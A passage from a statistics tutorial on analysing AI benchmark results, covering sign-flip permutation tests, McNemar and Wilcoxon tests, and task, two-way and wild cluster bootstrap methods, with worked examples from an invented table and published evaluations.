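The sign-flip test is a permutation test. Permutation tests go back to an experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935. As Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh recount in *Randomization Inference* (2024), a colleague of Fisher's claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a colleague who was guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, which is the p-value for a perfect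 result.

### The algorithm

If treatment and control trade places in a pair, the paired difference $d$ becomes $-d$. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the units to flip, such as tasks, and compute one paired difference $d_1,\dots,d_k$ for each.
2. Compute their mean $\bar d$.
3. Give each difference a sign $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and recompute the mean.
4. Repeat this for all $2^k$ patterns of signs, or for a large random sample of them.
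5. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as $\bar d$. Their share is the two-sided p-value.

With all patterns listed, this is

$$p=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{s}\mathbf 1\left\{\left|\frac1k\sum_i s_id_i\right|\ge|\bar d|\right\}.$$

The task means in the invented table are 6, 4, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 and 0, with a sum of 10. Eight tasks have 256 sign patterns, but flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only 16 are distinct. The sum ±6 ±4 ±1 ±1 is 10 or more in three of them (12, 10 and 10) and −10 or less in three others. The two-sided p-value is 6/16, or 0.375.

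Dividing the mean difference by its standard error does not change the p-value of this test, although it improves many other permutation tests. Flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences the same, so a sign pattern with a larger mean also has a larger t-value.

The test also yields a 95% confidence interval. The analyst subtracts a candidate effect from every task mean, runs the test on the results, and keeps the candidate in the interval if the p-value is above 0.05. In the invented table, the interval runs from −3.3 to 33.3 points, compared with −7.9 to 32.9 from the t-test on task means.

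### Listing every pattern or drawing some at random

A computer can easily list all the patterns for 20 units, about a million. The 87 tasks of SkillsBench have about $10^{26}$, so analysts draw $B$ patterns at random and count the number $b$ whose mean is at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the observed table, which is itself one of the possible sign patterns. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) proved in *Exact testing with random permutations* that with this rule the false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, however few patterns the analyst draws.

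The simpler estimate $b/B$ can be zero. In *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) warn that this estimate often raises the false-positive rate, particularly when the analyst runs many tests. For example, a leaderboard of 13 models has 78 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/78, or 0.00064. If two models are equally good, the chance that none of 1,000 random patterns reaches the observed difference is about 1/1,001, or 0.001. An analyst who reports $p=0$ in those cases therefore declares a difference more often than the threshold allows. With $(b+1)/(B+1)$, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 draws is 1/1,001, so the analyst needs at least 1,559 draws to reach the threshold.

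*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave more widely. It reports some p-values as $10^{-4}$ and explains that this is the lowest value a test with 10,000 sign patterns can give, not an estimate. The number of patterns also limits the precision of larger p-values. Near 0.05, the standard error of the p-value is about 0.007 with 1,000 patterns and 0.002 with 10,000.

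The random patterns must come from the full set, not just from "balanced" patterns, which flip exactly half of the units. Hemerik and Goeman warn against using only balanced patterns because the proof requires that applying one pattern in the set after another always gives a pattern in the set. Two balanced flips in a row can give an unbalanced one, and a test that uses only balanced patterns can produce far too many false positives.

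### When the p-value is exact

If the sharp null is true, the treatment changes nothing in any cell, so treatment and control scores come from the same distribution. Swapping the two labels within any unit would then give an equally likely table, so every sign pattern is equally likely given the sizes of the differences. The observed mean is in effect a random draw from the list of sign-flipped means, and it falls among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of units and any distribution of scores, provided the units are independent.

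The argument also works under the weaker condition that each unit's difference is symmetric around zero, so that a gain of 3 is as likely as a loss of 3. The sharp null implies this symmetry, since two scores drawn independently from one distribution are equally likely to differ by a given amount in either direction, but the average null does not, because many small losses can balance a few large gains.

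In the earlier population with an average effect of zero, one task in ten gains five successes and each of the others loses five ninths of a success. If a sample of eight tasks contains no gain, only two of the 256 sign patterns are as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is 0.008. This happens in 43% of samples, so the test rejects a true average null at the 5% level that often, and each time the scaffold appears to do harm. With 50 tasks, the test still rejects the null in about 11% of samples.

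The error disappears as the number of tasks grows. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this happens because the variance of the flipped means depends on the average squared difference, which equals the variance of the differences when their true mean is zero. In large samples, the flipped means and the real sampling error therefore follow the same normal distribution. Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove this for a broader class of tests and stress that it holds even for very skewed data. When gains are rare, "large" can mean hundreds of tasks, as the 11% at 50 tasks shows.

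Ritzwoller and colleagues also review a method for data with a few large clusters. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017) developed it in *Randomization tests under an approximate symmetry assumption*. The analyst estimates the effect separately in each cluster and flips the signs of these estimates. An average over many observations is nearly normal, and so nearly symmetric, even if single observations are not. The test can therefore work with a few clusters, as long as each one is large.

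Averaging within each repository would suit a benchmark with 40 tasks from each of several repositories if the true effect were the same in every repository. Averaging makes the noise within a repository symmetric but does not change the differences between repositories. If the scaffold helps a lot in one repository and hurts slightly in the others, the estimates stay skewed however many tasks each repository has. Likewise, running a hundred attempts per cell instead of ten would not make the task effects in the invented table any more symmetric.

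Sign flips also avoid a problem with permutation tests on unpaired data, where the two conditions run on different tasks and the test shuffles the labels across all of them. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that such a test of equal means can reject a true null almost every time if one group is much smaller and its scores vary much more.

### Which unit to flip

The analyst can flip single cells, whole tasks or whole models. The average is 1.25 in each case, but the p-values are very different.

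| Unit flipped | Distinct patterns | At least as extreme | p | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each cell | 16,777,216 | 122,650 | 0.007 | the treatment changes nothing in any cell |
| whole tasks | 16 | 6 | 0.375 | no average effect on new tasks, with these four models |
| whole models | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | no average effect on these eight tasks, with new models |

For the cells, a normal approximation avoids the long count. The squares of the 32 entries add up to 234, so the flipped sums have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{234}$, or 15.3. The observed sum of 40 is 2.61 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.009.

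Flipping the sign of each cell separately is valid under the sharp null because the runs in different cells are then independent, and the small p-value shows that the scaffold changed something. But for a claim about new tasks, this test has the same flaw as the t-test on 32 cells. Flipping the signs of a task's four cells together avoids that flaw.

Flipping the signs of all of a model's differences together tests for a gain that is consistent across models. Because all four models gained, only the observed signs and their complete reversal give a result as extreme as the data. Like the t-test on model means, this test ignores the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

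None of these flips suits a claim about new tasks and new models together. In the decomposition behind the variance formula, each difference is $a_i+b_j+c_{ij}$ when the average effect is zero. Flipping whole tasks with signs $s_i$ gives the mean

$$\frac1n\sum_i s_ia_i+\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i s_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_j b_j\Bigr)+\frac1{nm}\sum_{i,j}s_ic_{ij}.$$

The first term has the right variance, $\sigma_a^2/n$. In the second, the random signs mostly cancel, which leaves a variance of $\sigma_b^2/(nm)$ instead of $\sigma_b^2/m$. The flipped means therefore understate the variance from the choice of models. Flipping whole models understates the variance from the choice of tasks in the same way.

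Multiplying each cell by both a task sign and a model sign does not help, because the variance of the mean is $(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2)/(nm)$, the same as for flipping single cells. Only flipping the entire table at once preserves the dependence within tasks and within models. But that gives just two possible means with the same absolute value, so the two-sided p-value is always 1. A mixed model with random slopes for tasks and models can include both sources of error.

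When units are nested, the analyst should flip signs by group, using the largest groups whose members depend on each other and over which the conclusion is meant to generalise. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) extends sign flips to regressions on repeated measurements, flipping one total per subject instead of one value per observation.

The same issue arises when analysts compare many models at once and shuffle model names instead of flipping signs. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy use of the correct programs they write in seven programming languages. It tests whether the models differ at all by randomly reassigning the 13 names within each combination of problem and language. To compare pairs of models, it resamples whole problems, because results for one problem in different languages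 are correlated. That correlation could also matter for the first test. If a model that chooses a slow algorithm in Python tends to choose it in Java as well, it would be safer to reassign the names once per problem and keep that assignment across languages.

### Scenario families in FDE-Bench

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan et al., 2026) gives a clear example of flipping whole groups. The benchmark has 136 tasks in which an agent must configure software so that it runs as a working service. Seven models attempted each task once with the same scaffold. The tasks form 14 "scenario families", such as repairing failed builds or setting up alerts, with 3 to 18 tasks each. Tasks in one family share much of their structure, so Ding and colleagues flip the signs of all the differences in a family together.

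The difference between two models on each task is 1, 0 or −1. The test adds up the differences within each family, gives each of the 14 sums a random sign and divides the total by 136. There are $2^{14}=16{,}384$ sign patterns, few enough to list in full.

| Comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash (75.0% of tasks solved) | Solved by the other model | Patterns at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 24 | 0.0015 |
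| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 9,728 | 0.59 |

The first p-value is still below 0.0024, the Bonferroni threshold for the 21 pairs among seven models. The three-task gap in the second comparison is not distinguishable from chance with this test.

Large families count for more in this test because they contribute more tasks to the total. For tests that flip clusters, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) shows that the p-value becomes accurate as the number of clusters grows if no cluster dominates, meaning that the sum of the squared shares of observations in each cluster approaches zero. For FDE-Bench this sum is 0.085, close to the 0.071 that 14 equal families would give. With a small, fixed number of clusters, the test still depends on symmetry.

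Flipping signs by family is a cautious choice. It treats the 14 families as a sample of kinds of deployment work, so it suits claims about new kinds. Someone who cares only about more tasks from the same 14 families could flip each task's sign separately.

A permutation test also treats the scoring method as fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading answers with a language model and a list of criteria, and compare research agents from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. Google's agent scored higher with both judge models, but the p-value from a paired permutation test was 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash. Flipping signs for a different unit, such as groups of questions, would not have revealed this dependence on the judge.

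### The smallest attainable p-value

The observed pattern and its mirror image are always at least as extreme as the data. With $k$ units, the two-sided p-value can therefore never be lower than

$$\frac{2}{2^k}=2^{1-k}.$$

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125 for four units, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so no result from fewer than six units can be significant at the 5% level. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 15 pairs of models, 0.0033, requires at least ten units.

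Units with a difference of zero do not count towards $k$. Only four of the eight tasks in the invented table have a non-zero mean difference, so flipping whole tasks could not have given a p-value below 0.125, even if T1 and T2 had gained the full ten successes. If a treatment affects only five tasks of a large benchmark and leaves every other score unchanged, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

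When all the differences have the same sign, the p-value equals its minimum possible value, regardless of their size. The four models in the invented table would give a p-value of 0.125 whether each had gained one point or fifty.

Ties between flipped means also affect the p-value. Of the six patterns that produced 0.375, two have means more extreme than the observed one, and four, including the observed pattern, equal it. Counting every tie in full keeps the test valid but makes it conservative, as often happens with pass/fail scores or small counts. Hemerik and Goeman describe a version that multiplies the number of ties by a random number between 0 and 1. Its false-positive rate is exactly the chosen level, but two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions. For the invented table, this version would give a p-value anywhere between 0.125 and 0.375.

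### McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on pass/fail tasks with one attempt each, is a special case of the sign-flip test. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that succeed only under treatment and $c$ the number that succeed only under control. All other tasks have a difference of zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. The remaining differences are all 1 or −1, so the mean depends only on how many are positive, and the p-value is the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the data. For large samples, analysts use the normal approximation to this test, which compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution.

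Ding and colleagues used the exact version of the test to compare a junior engineer with an autonomous agent on 25 FDE-Bench tasks. The engineer, who directed Claude Sonnet 5 through the Claude Code scaffold, solved 23, and the same model on its own solved 18. Their results differed on seven tasks, six of which the engineer solved. Seven tasks have 128 possible sign patterns, and 16 are at least as uneven as this one, so the p-value is 0.125. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.059, which is too low because the sample is so small.

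McNemar's test is misleading when results depend on each other. Rao and Callison-Burch checked 819 decisions about whether students' chemistry answers met particular criteria. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions and introducing 32 new errors. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02, but they declined to use it because several decisions concern the same student's answer, and they reported the gain as descriptive. A valid sign-flip test would flip the signs of all the differences for one answer together.

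The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces each difference with the rank of its absolute value, keeping the sign, before flipping the signs. In the invented table, the non-zero task means 6, 4, 1 and −1 get the signed ranks 4, 3, 1.5 and −1.5. These sum to 7, and six of the 16 sign patterns give a sum at least as far from zero, so the p-value is again 0.375.

Ranks limit the influence of a single extreme task, which can be useful, but they also change the hypothesis being tested. This change can matter a lot when effects are skewed. If ten of 100 tasks from the skewed population gain five successes each and the other 90 lose five ninths of a success each, the mean difference is exactly zero, so a sign-flip test on the mean gives a p-value of 1. The Wilcoxon statistic is about six standard deviations below zero, because most tasks lost a little. An evaluator who wants to know whether the typical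 task gets worse might accept that result, but it is little evidence about the average score on a leaderboard.

### One test per model in a code-review study

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* applies the sign-flip test to seven models separately. Each model had to correct 36 synthetic R scripts. In the control condition it received a plain list of the requested changes, and in the treatment condition it received comments that quoted the relevant lines of code. Every model attempted every task 13 times in each condition.

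The analysis first averages the 13 attempts at each task, so that each task supplies one difference per model. Averaging is needed because differences within a task can be strongly correlated. For Claude Sonnet's output length, the intraclass correlation of the paired differences within a task was 0.78, so the 468 pairs of runs provided about as much information as 45 independent pairs. For one smaller model's correctness, the correlation was 0.95.

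The study uses every sign pattern when there are at most 20 tasks. For all 36 tasks, it draws 100,000 patterns and includes the observed one in the count. The comments significantly shortened the answers of both Claude models after Holm's correction across the models. The typical answer was 50.5% shorter for Sonnet and 14.7% shorter for Opus. Each test treats its model as fixed, so the results don't support formal inference about models outside the study.

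The study justifies the symmetry assumption on the grounds that the null hypothesis implies it. The sharp null does imply symmetry, but the study defines its null as a mean difference of zero over a population of tasks, which does not. It repeats each test with Wilcoxon ranks as a check. This limits the influence of a few extreme tasks, but the Wilcoxon test also assumes symmetry.

The tasks come in six sizes, from scripts under ten lines to over 1,000, with six tasks of each size. The smallest possible p-value within a size is 0.031, and Holm's correction across the six sizes raises it to 0.19. The study therefore reports results for individual sizes only descriptively.

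In a follow-up experiment on 18 tasks, the test and a mixed model gave different results for Llama 3.1. In some comparisons, Llama 3.1 never succeeded in one condition and succeeded in 8.5% of runs in the other, with the successes spread over nine tasks. Nine differences with the same sign give a p-value of $2^{-8}$, or 0.004, however small the gains are. The mixed model had a random slope for each task and also accounted for the uneven size of the gains, and in it the effect was not significant after Holm's correction. The study concludes that the evidence for this effect is not strong.

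## Bootstrap resampling of whole tasks

A sign-flip test starts from a hypothesis about the treatment. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, more directly estimates how much a result would change if someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks from the same population. It simulates each repetition by drawing tasks with replacement from the benchmark and recomputing the result. The spread of the results over many such draws approximates the spread over real repetitions. The method also works for summaries that have no convenient formula for the standard error, such as a median gain or the ratio of two pass rates.

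### Drawing tasks with replacement

For a table with $n$ tasks, the task bootstrap has five steps:

1. Average the repeated attempts within each cell.
2. Draw $n$ tasks at random with replacement. Some tasks come up several times, and on average a little over a third do not come up at all.
3. For every drawn task, copy its whole row, with the scores of all models under treatment and control.
4. Recompute the average effect, or whatever summary the evaluation reports, from the copied rows.
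5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error. The range from their 2.5th to 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

Copying whole rows preserves the pairing between treatment and control. Drawing separate sets of tasks for the two would bring back the differences in difficulty that pairing removes. If the summary comes from a mixed model, each copy of a repeated task in a resample needs its own label, because otherwise the software treats the copies as extra attempts at one task.

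More resamples reduce the random error of the computation but do not make up for having too few tasks. This random error is about 7% of the standard error with 100 resamples and about 0.7% with 10,000.

### Resampling the wrong unit

*ClawsBench* uses this procedure for all its intervals. Each model attempted each task five times, and the analysis averages the five results before resampling the tasks 10,000 times. On the 20 tasks that measure ordinary success, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of its runs with the OpenClaw scaffold and full instructions, with an interval from 42% to 82%. Resampling the 100 runs as if they were independent would give an interval from about 54% to 72%, less than half as wide.

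The bootstrap resamples whole tasks because attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, with an intraclass correlation of 0.48 in the benchmark's pilot. If it resampled single runs, each resample would contain runs from nearly all tasks, and its average would hardly reflect the chance involved in choosing the tasks.

McCullagh's *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* derives formulas for how several resampling schemes affect the average of grouped observations. The table below applies those formulas to a benchmark with many tasks, five attempts per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.48.

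| What the analyst resamples | Standard error, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|
| attempts within each task, keeping all tasks | 0.38 |
| all runs in one pool | 0.59 |
| whole tasks | 1.00 |
| tasks, then attempts within each drawn task | 1.07 |

Resampling only the attempts measures chance variation on a fixed list of tasks. This suits a claim about benchmark accuracy, but with five attempts per task the standard error is about 11% too small even for that claim. Resampling tasks and then attempts counts some of the chance variation twice, because the task averages already vary partly by chance in the attempts, and redrawing the attempts adds that variation again. McCullagh found that resampling whole groups, which here are tasks, gives the best standard error for an average.

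### Bootstrap standard errors for the invented table

In the invented table, each cell holds an average over attempts, so the analyst can resample cells, tasks, models, or tasks and models together. The last column gives the standard errors from the t-tests and, for tasks and models together, from the mixed model.

| Resampled unit | Bootstrap standard error | Standard error from a formula |
|---|---|---|
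| cells | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| tasks | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| models | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| tasks and models | 0.82 | 0.86 |

An analyst using the bootstrap must therefore still decide what counts as one observation. Resampling the four models gives an error nearly twenty times smaller than resampling the eight tasks, for the same reason as in the t-tests: every resample of the models contains the same eight tasks.

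The bootstrap errors are all somewhat smaller than the ones from formulas. A resample comes from the eight observed tasks, so the bootstrap treats these tasks as the whole population and measures their spread around their own average. They lie closer to that average than to the unknown population average. The t-test corrects for this by dividing the sum of squares by $n-1$, whereas the bootstrap in effect divides by $n$. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of

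$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

which is 0.935 for eight tasks, and $0.86\times0.935$ is 0.81. With four models the factor is 0.87. With 50 tasks it is 0.99, and the shortfall no longer matters.

### Percentile and studentized intervals

The percentile interval for the task bootstrap runs from −0.125 to 3 extra successes in ten, or from −1.25 to 30 percentage points. The lower end is just below zero because about 10% of resamples contain neither T1 nor T2, and the average effect in those resamples is close to zero. About 3.8% of resamples have an average effect of −0.125 or less, but only 1.8% have one of −0.25 or less, so the 2.5th percentile is exactly −0.125.

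The t-test on task means gave a much lower starting point, −7.9 points. The percentile interval is about a quarter narrower than the t interval, partly because of the factor of 0.935. In addition, the percentile interval lacks the t distribution's allowance for a standard error estimated from few tasks. (An interval this close to zero can also lead to a different verdict from a permutation test.)

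A studentized interval corrects both problems. For every resample, the analyst computes the average $\bar d^*$ and also its standard error $\mathrm{SE}^*$, and combines them into

$$t^*=\frac{\bar d^*-\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}^*}.$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the −1.96 and 1.96 of the normal distribution, and the interval is

$$\bigl[\;\bar d-t^*_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE},\;\;\bar d-t^*_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}\;\bigr].$$

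Any constant factor in the standard error cancels, because it appears in both $\mathrm{SE}$ and $\mathrm{SE}^*$. The percentiles also reflect how much the estimated standard error varies from sample to sample and how skewed the data are. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, give a theoretical reason for using bootstrapped t-values. As the number of clusters grows, the error rate of a test that uses them approaches the intended 5% faster than that of a test that uses the bootstrap only to estimate the standard error.

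The standard error computed inside each resample must also account for clustering. Cameron and colleagues describe an earlier study of economic policies that bootstrapped t-values using ordinary standard errors. Its results were worse than those from clustered standard errors without a bootstrap.

For the invented table, the studentized interval runs from −2.7 to 90 points. The upper end is so high because some resamples include neither T1 nor T2. These resamples have averages near zero, and their tasks differ so little that the standard errors are tiny, which makes $t^*$ equal to −9 or less in nearly 3% of all resamples. In one resample out of 256, every drawn task has a mean of exactly zero, so the standard error is zero and $t^*$ is minus infinity.

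An upper limit of 90 points reflects a real weakness of the data, though it is useless as a forecast. If a benchmark of eight tasks can easily miss every task that gains, the observed benchmark may also have missed some, and the true average could be far above 12.5 points. With 40 tasks in the same proportions, only about one resample in 100,000 would contain no large gain, and the problem would disappear.

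Like the standard interval, the bootstrap fails when all tasks have the same result. *ClawsBench* reports an interval of 0% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on none of the 20 tasks when it used the OpenClaw scaffold without added instructions. Studentizing does not help, because the standard error is also zero, but the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

### Resampling tasks and models together

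If the conclusion should extend to new models as well as new tasks, the analyst can resample both. The two-way bootstrap draws $n$ tasks with replacement, independently draws $m$ models with replacement, and keeps the cell for every pairing of a drawn task with a drawn model. If T1 and M3 are each drawn twice, their cell appears four times. Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap, after the pigeonhole model that Cornfield and Tukey used in 1956.

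Owen compared its variance with the true one for tables of any shape, including tables with many gaps. As before, $N$ is the number of filled cells and $\nu_a$ the average number of filled cells in a cell's row, while $\nu_b$ is the same quantity for columns. The true variance of the average is

$$\frac{\nu_a\sigma_a^2+\nu_b\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}{N}.$$

Resampling single cells, which Owen calls the naive bootstrap, gives approximately

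$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}{N},$$

so the factors $\nu_a$ and $\nu_b$ are missing. In large tables with many gaps, the two-way bootstrap gives approximately

$$\frac{(\nu_a+2)\sigma_a^2+(\nu_b+2)\sigma_b^2+3\sigma_c^2}{N}.$$

The extra terms make the estimate too large, which Owen describes as "mildly conservative". When $\nu_a$ and $\nu_b$ are in the hundreds, adding 2 to them changes little. The factor of 3 arises because the noise in single cells adds $\sigma_c^2/N$ to the variance of a resample in each of three ways. It makes the task averages more variable, makes the model averages more variable, and remains in the individual cells.

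Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, consider this a minor drawback. The two-way bootstrap overstates the variance by a factor of at most about three, whereas the naive bootstrap can understate it by the far larger factors seen in the Netflix film ratings. They also extended the method to more than two crossed factors. With three factors, such as tasks, models and scaffolds, the bootstrap counts the noise seven times, compared with three times for two factors. Their version gives every task, model and scaffold a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, then multiplies the weights that apply to each cell. For very large data sets, this is easier to compute than drawing rows and columns.

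Owen tested the two-way bootstrap on a very small effect. Netflix customers gave films an average of 3.616 stars on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. In ten resamples of customers and films, the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so it was very unlikely to be chance. The resampled average for each day was slightly biased, but the two biases nearly cancelled in the difference. This is a reason to compute an evaluation's treatment effect within each resample instead of bootstrapping the treatment and control scores separately.

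### Why no resampling scheme is exact

The two-way bootstrap is only approximately right. McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme can be exactly right for a crossed table if it chooses which rows, columns or cells to copy without using the scores. This applies to every bootstrap described so far.

In a full table, only one estimate of the variance of the average is unbiased among those that are quadratic in the scores and treat all tasks alike and all models alike. It uses the mean squares from the analysis of variance:

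$$\frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{task}}+\mathrm{MS}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{MS}_{\text{residual}}}{nm}.$$

Because of the minus sign, this estimate can be negative when tasks and models differ very little. A bootstrap variance is quadratic in the scores, so it could be unbiased only if it equaled this formula. It cannot equal the formula, because it is the variance of a set of resampled averages, so it is never negative.

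For the invented table, the estimated variance is $(23.71+0.083-0.845)/32$, or 0.717, and the standard error is 0.85. Setting the negative model variance to zero, as the mixed model does, raises the standard error to 0.86. McCullagh regards this version of the formula as satisfactory for large tables. A plain average over a full table therefore doesn't need a two-way bootstrap, which is more useful for tables with gaps and for summaries other than the average.

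*Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2019) proves that, despite the theorem, the two-way bootstrap becomes accurate for averages and many other statistics as the numbers of rows and columns both grow. The main exception is a table in which neither tasks nor models differ systematically, so only cell noise remains. The bootstrap variance is then three times the true variance.

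### Two-way resampling with only four models

Evaluations rarely have a large number of models. For a full table, McCullagh gives the expected value of the two-way bootstrap variance exactly. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\left(3-\frac2n-\frac2m+\frac1{nm}\right)\frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm}.$$

With eight tasks and four models, the task term is 1/8 too small, the model term is 1/4 too small, and the cell term is 2.28 times its correct size. The total variance estimate is too large only if $\sigma_c^2$ exceeds about $0.39\sigma_a^2+1.56\sigma_b^2$. In the invented table, the task variance is far larger than the cell variance, so the method is slightly optimistic instead of conservative, giving a standard error of 0.82 instead of 0.86.

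Owen's formula contains an extra $2\sigma_a^2$ and $2\sigma_b^2$, which arise only in tables with many gaps and so are absent here. Owen also considers a correction that subtracts twice the naive bootstrap variance from the two-way bootstrap variance. Without those extra terms, the correction would lower the standard error in the invented table to 0.56, far below the correct value.

The shortfall is worse when differences between models dominate the error. Suppose a benchmark has thousands of tasks and the treatment effect varies a lot among the four models tested. The bootstrap standard error is then about 13% too small on average, and the percentile interval extends only about two standard errors to each side, whereas a t interval with three degrees of freedom extends 3.18. As a result, the percentile interval is roughly half as wide as it should be. Resampling four models can produce only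 35 different combinations, and no resampled average can lie outside the range of the four observed effects.

A two-way bootstrap with four models can seem cautious but give little protection against an unusual set of models. Resampling only the tasks and treating the four models as fixed gives an interval with a clear meaning if the report limits its conclusions to those models.

### When the tasks themselves form clusters

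Sometimes the task is too small a unit to resample. To draw a conclusion about new code repositories, the analyst has to resample whole repositories, just as a sign-flip test flips whole groups of related tasks. A set of 500 tasks may come from only a dozen repositories, and a bootstrap of a dozen units has the same problems as the bootstrap of the eight invented tasks.

Cameron and colleagues found that the usual tests with clustered standard errors reject a true null hypothesis too often with five to 30 clusters. In their simulations, tests at the 5% level rejected about 10% of the time. Many benchmarks fall within this range, including MMLU-Pro, with 14 subjects, and SWE-bench Verified, with 12 repositories.

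However, no fixed number of clusters is always enough. More recent research shows that the number needed depends on how similar the clusters are and how evenly the observations are spread among them. Thirty clusters may be too few if one of them holds half the data. Tests can also be very unreliable if only a few clusters receive the treatment, but an evaluation avoids that problem when every task appears under both treatment and control.

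Cameron and colleagues recommend a method that does not redraw clusters. When an analyst redraws 12 repositories with replacement, any given repository is missing from 35% of the resamples, and the number of tasks changes every time. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every resample and randomly reverses its deviations instead. For a single average effect, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the hypothesised effect, usually zero, from every paired difference.
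2. For each cluster, toss a coin. On heads, keep the cluster's values, and on tails, reverse the signs of all of them.
3. Add the hypothesised effect back and recompute the t-value.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the recomputed t-value is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

If the analyst uses the average instead of the t-value, the procedure is identical to the sign-flip test applied to whole clusters. The wild bootstrap also works for regressions, where the analyst flips the signs of the residuals (the parts of the scores that the regression does not explain). Most guidance now recommends imposing the null hypothesis before computing the residuals, as in step 1.

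In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, the method worked well with as few as five clusters, although the theory behind it originally assumed many clusters. *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* instead assumes a few clusters with many observations in each, and gives conditions under which the version without t-values is valid. Even under those conditions, five clusters cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625.

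### Clustering a leaderboard by repository

Clustering by repository can change the results a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of resampling their SWE-bench Verified table.

The main analysis draws 268 tasks per resample instead of 500 because smaller resamples suit rankings better. The gaps between nearly equal models in the observed results are partly luck, but a full-size resample mostly preserves them. A smaller resample is noisier, so it often reorders models that the data cannot reliably separate. In simulated benchmarks with known abilities, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting it reduced the error to 0.46 points with full-size resamples and 0.21 with smaller ones.

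For each model, Xu and colleagues then find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of the draws. A tier is a group of neighbouring models whose ranges all share at least one rank. Under this rule, the leading tier has 13 models.

The study repeated the analysis with a wild cluster bootstrap that treats the 12 repositories as clusters. The bootstrap multiplies each repository's deviations by one of six numbers between −1.22 and 1.22, chosen at random, and uses the same number for all models. With six possible numbers, 12 clusters have about two billion possible patterns, compared with 4,096 when a coin toss chooses between two.

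| Resampling scheme | Estimated excess in the top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|
| tasks from all repositories together | 1.12 points | 13 |
| tasks within each repository | 1.20 points | 12 |
| whole repositories (wild cluster bootstrap) | 1.16 points | 4 |

The estimated excess barely depends on the method, but the leading tier shrinks from 13 models to four. These estimates of the excess treat the tie for first place differently from the main analysis, which gave 0.9 points. Resampling within each repository keeps the mix of repositories roughly constant, so it suits a claim about new issues from the same 12 projects.

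The direction of the change is surprising, because allowing for clusters usually adds uncertainty. The change is probably due partly to a difference in noise. The cluster version produces noise on the scale of all 500 tasks, whereas the main analysis uses resamples of 268, which are about 1.4 times as noisy. Models are therefore easier to separate in the cluster version even if issues from the same repository have nothing in common. Clustering also made the leading tier smaller or left it unchanged in the other four SWE-bench leaderboards in the study, which fits this explanation.

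The repositories are also very unequal in size. The web framework Django accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks. The method measures each repository's deviation from the overall average, but Django pulls that average toward its own, so its deviation looks too small. The estimated variance is therefore about a quarter too small if the tasks are independent, and more than half too small if large differences between repositories dominate. This makes the drop from 13 models to four weak evidence that SWE-bench Verified has a clear top four.

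Xu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. Their proof that the method recovers the right tiers covers only independent tasks, and they call the cluster analysis a "stress test" because it has only 12 clusters. They give the same warning about the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, where the 114 tasks form only three clusters. There, clustering raised the estimated excess in the top score from 0.18 to 1.05 points and lowered the share of draws in which the leading model came first from 94.3% to 75.5%.

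## Counting the models that improved

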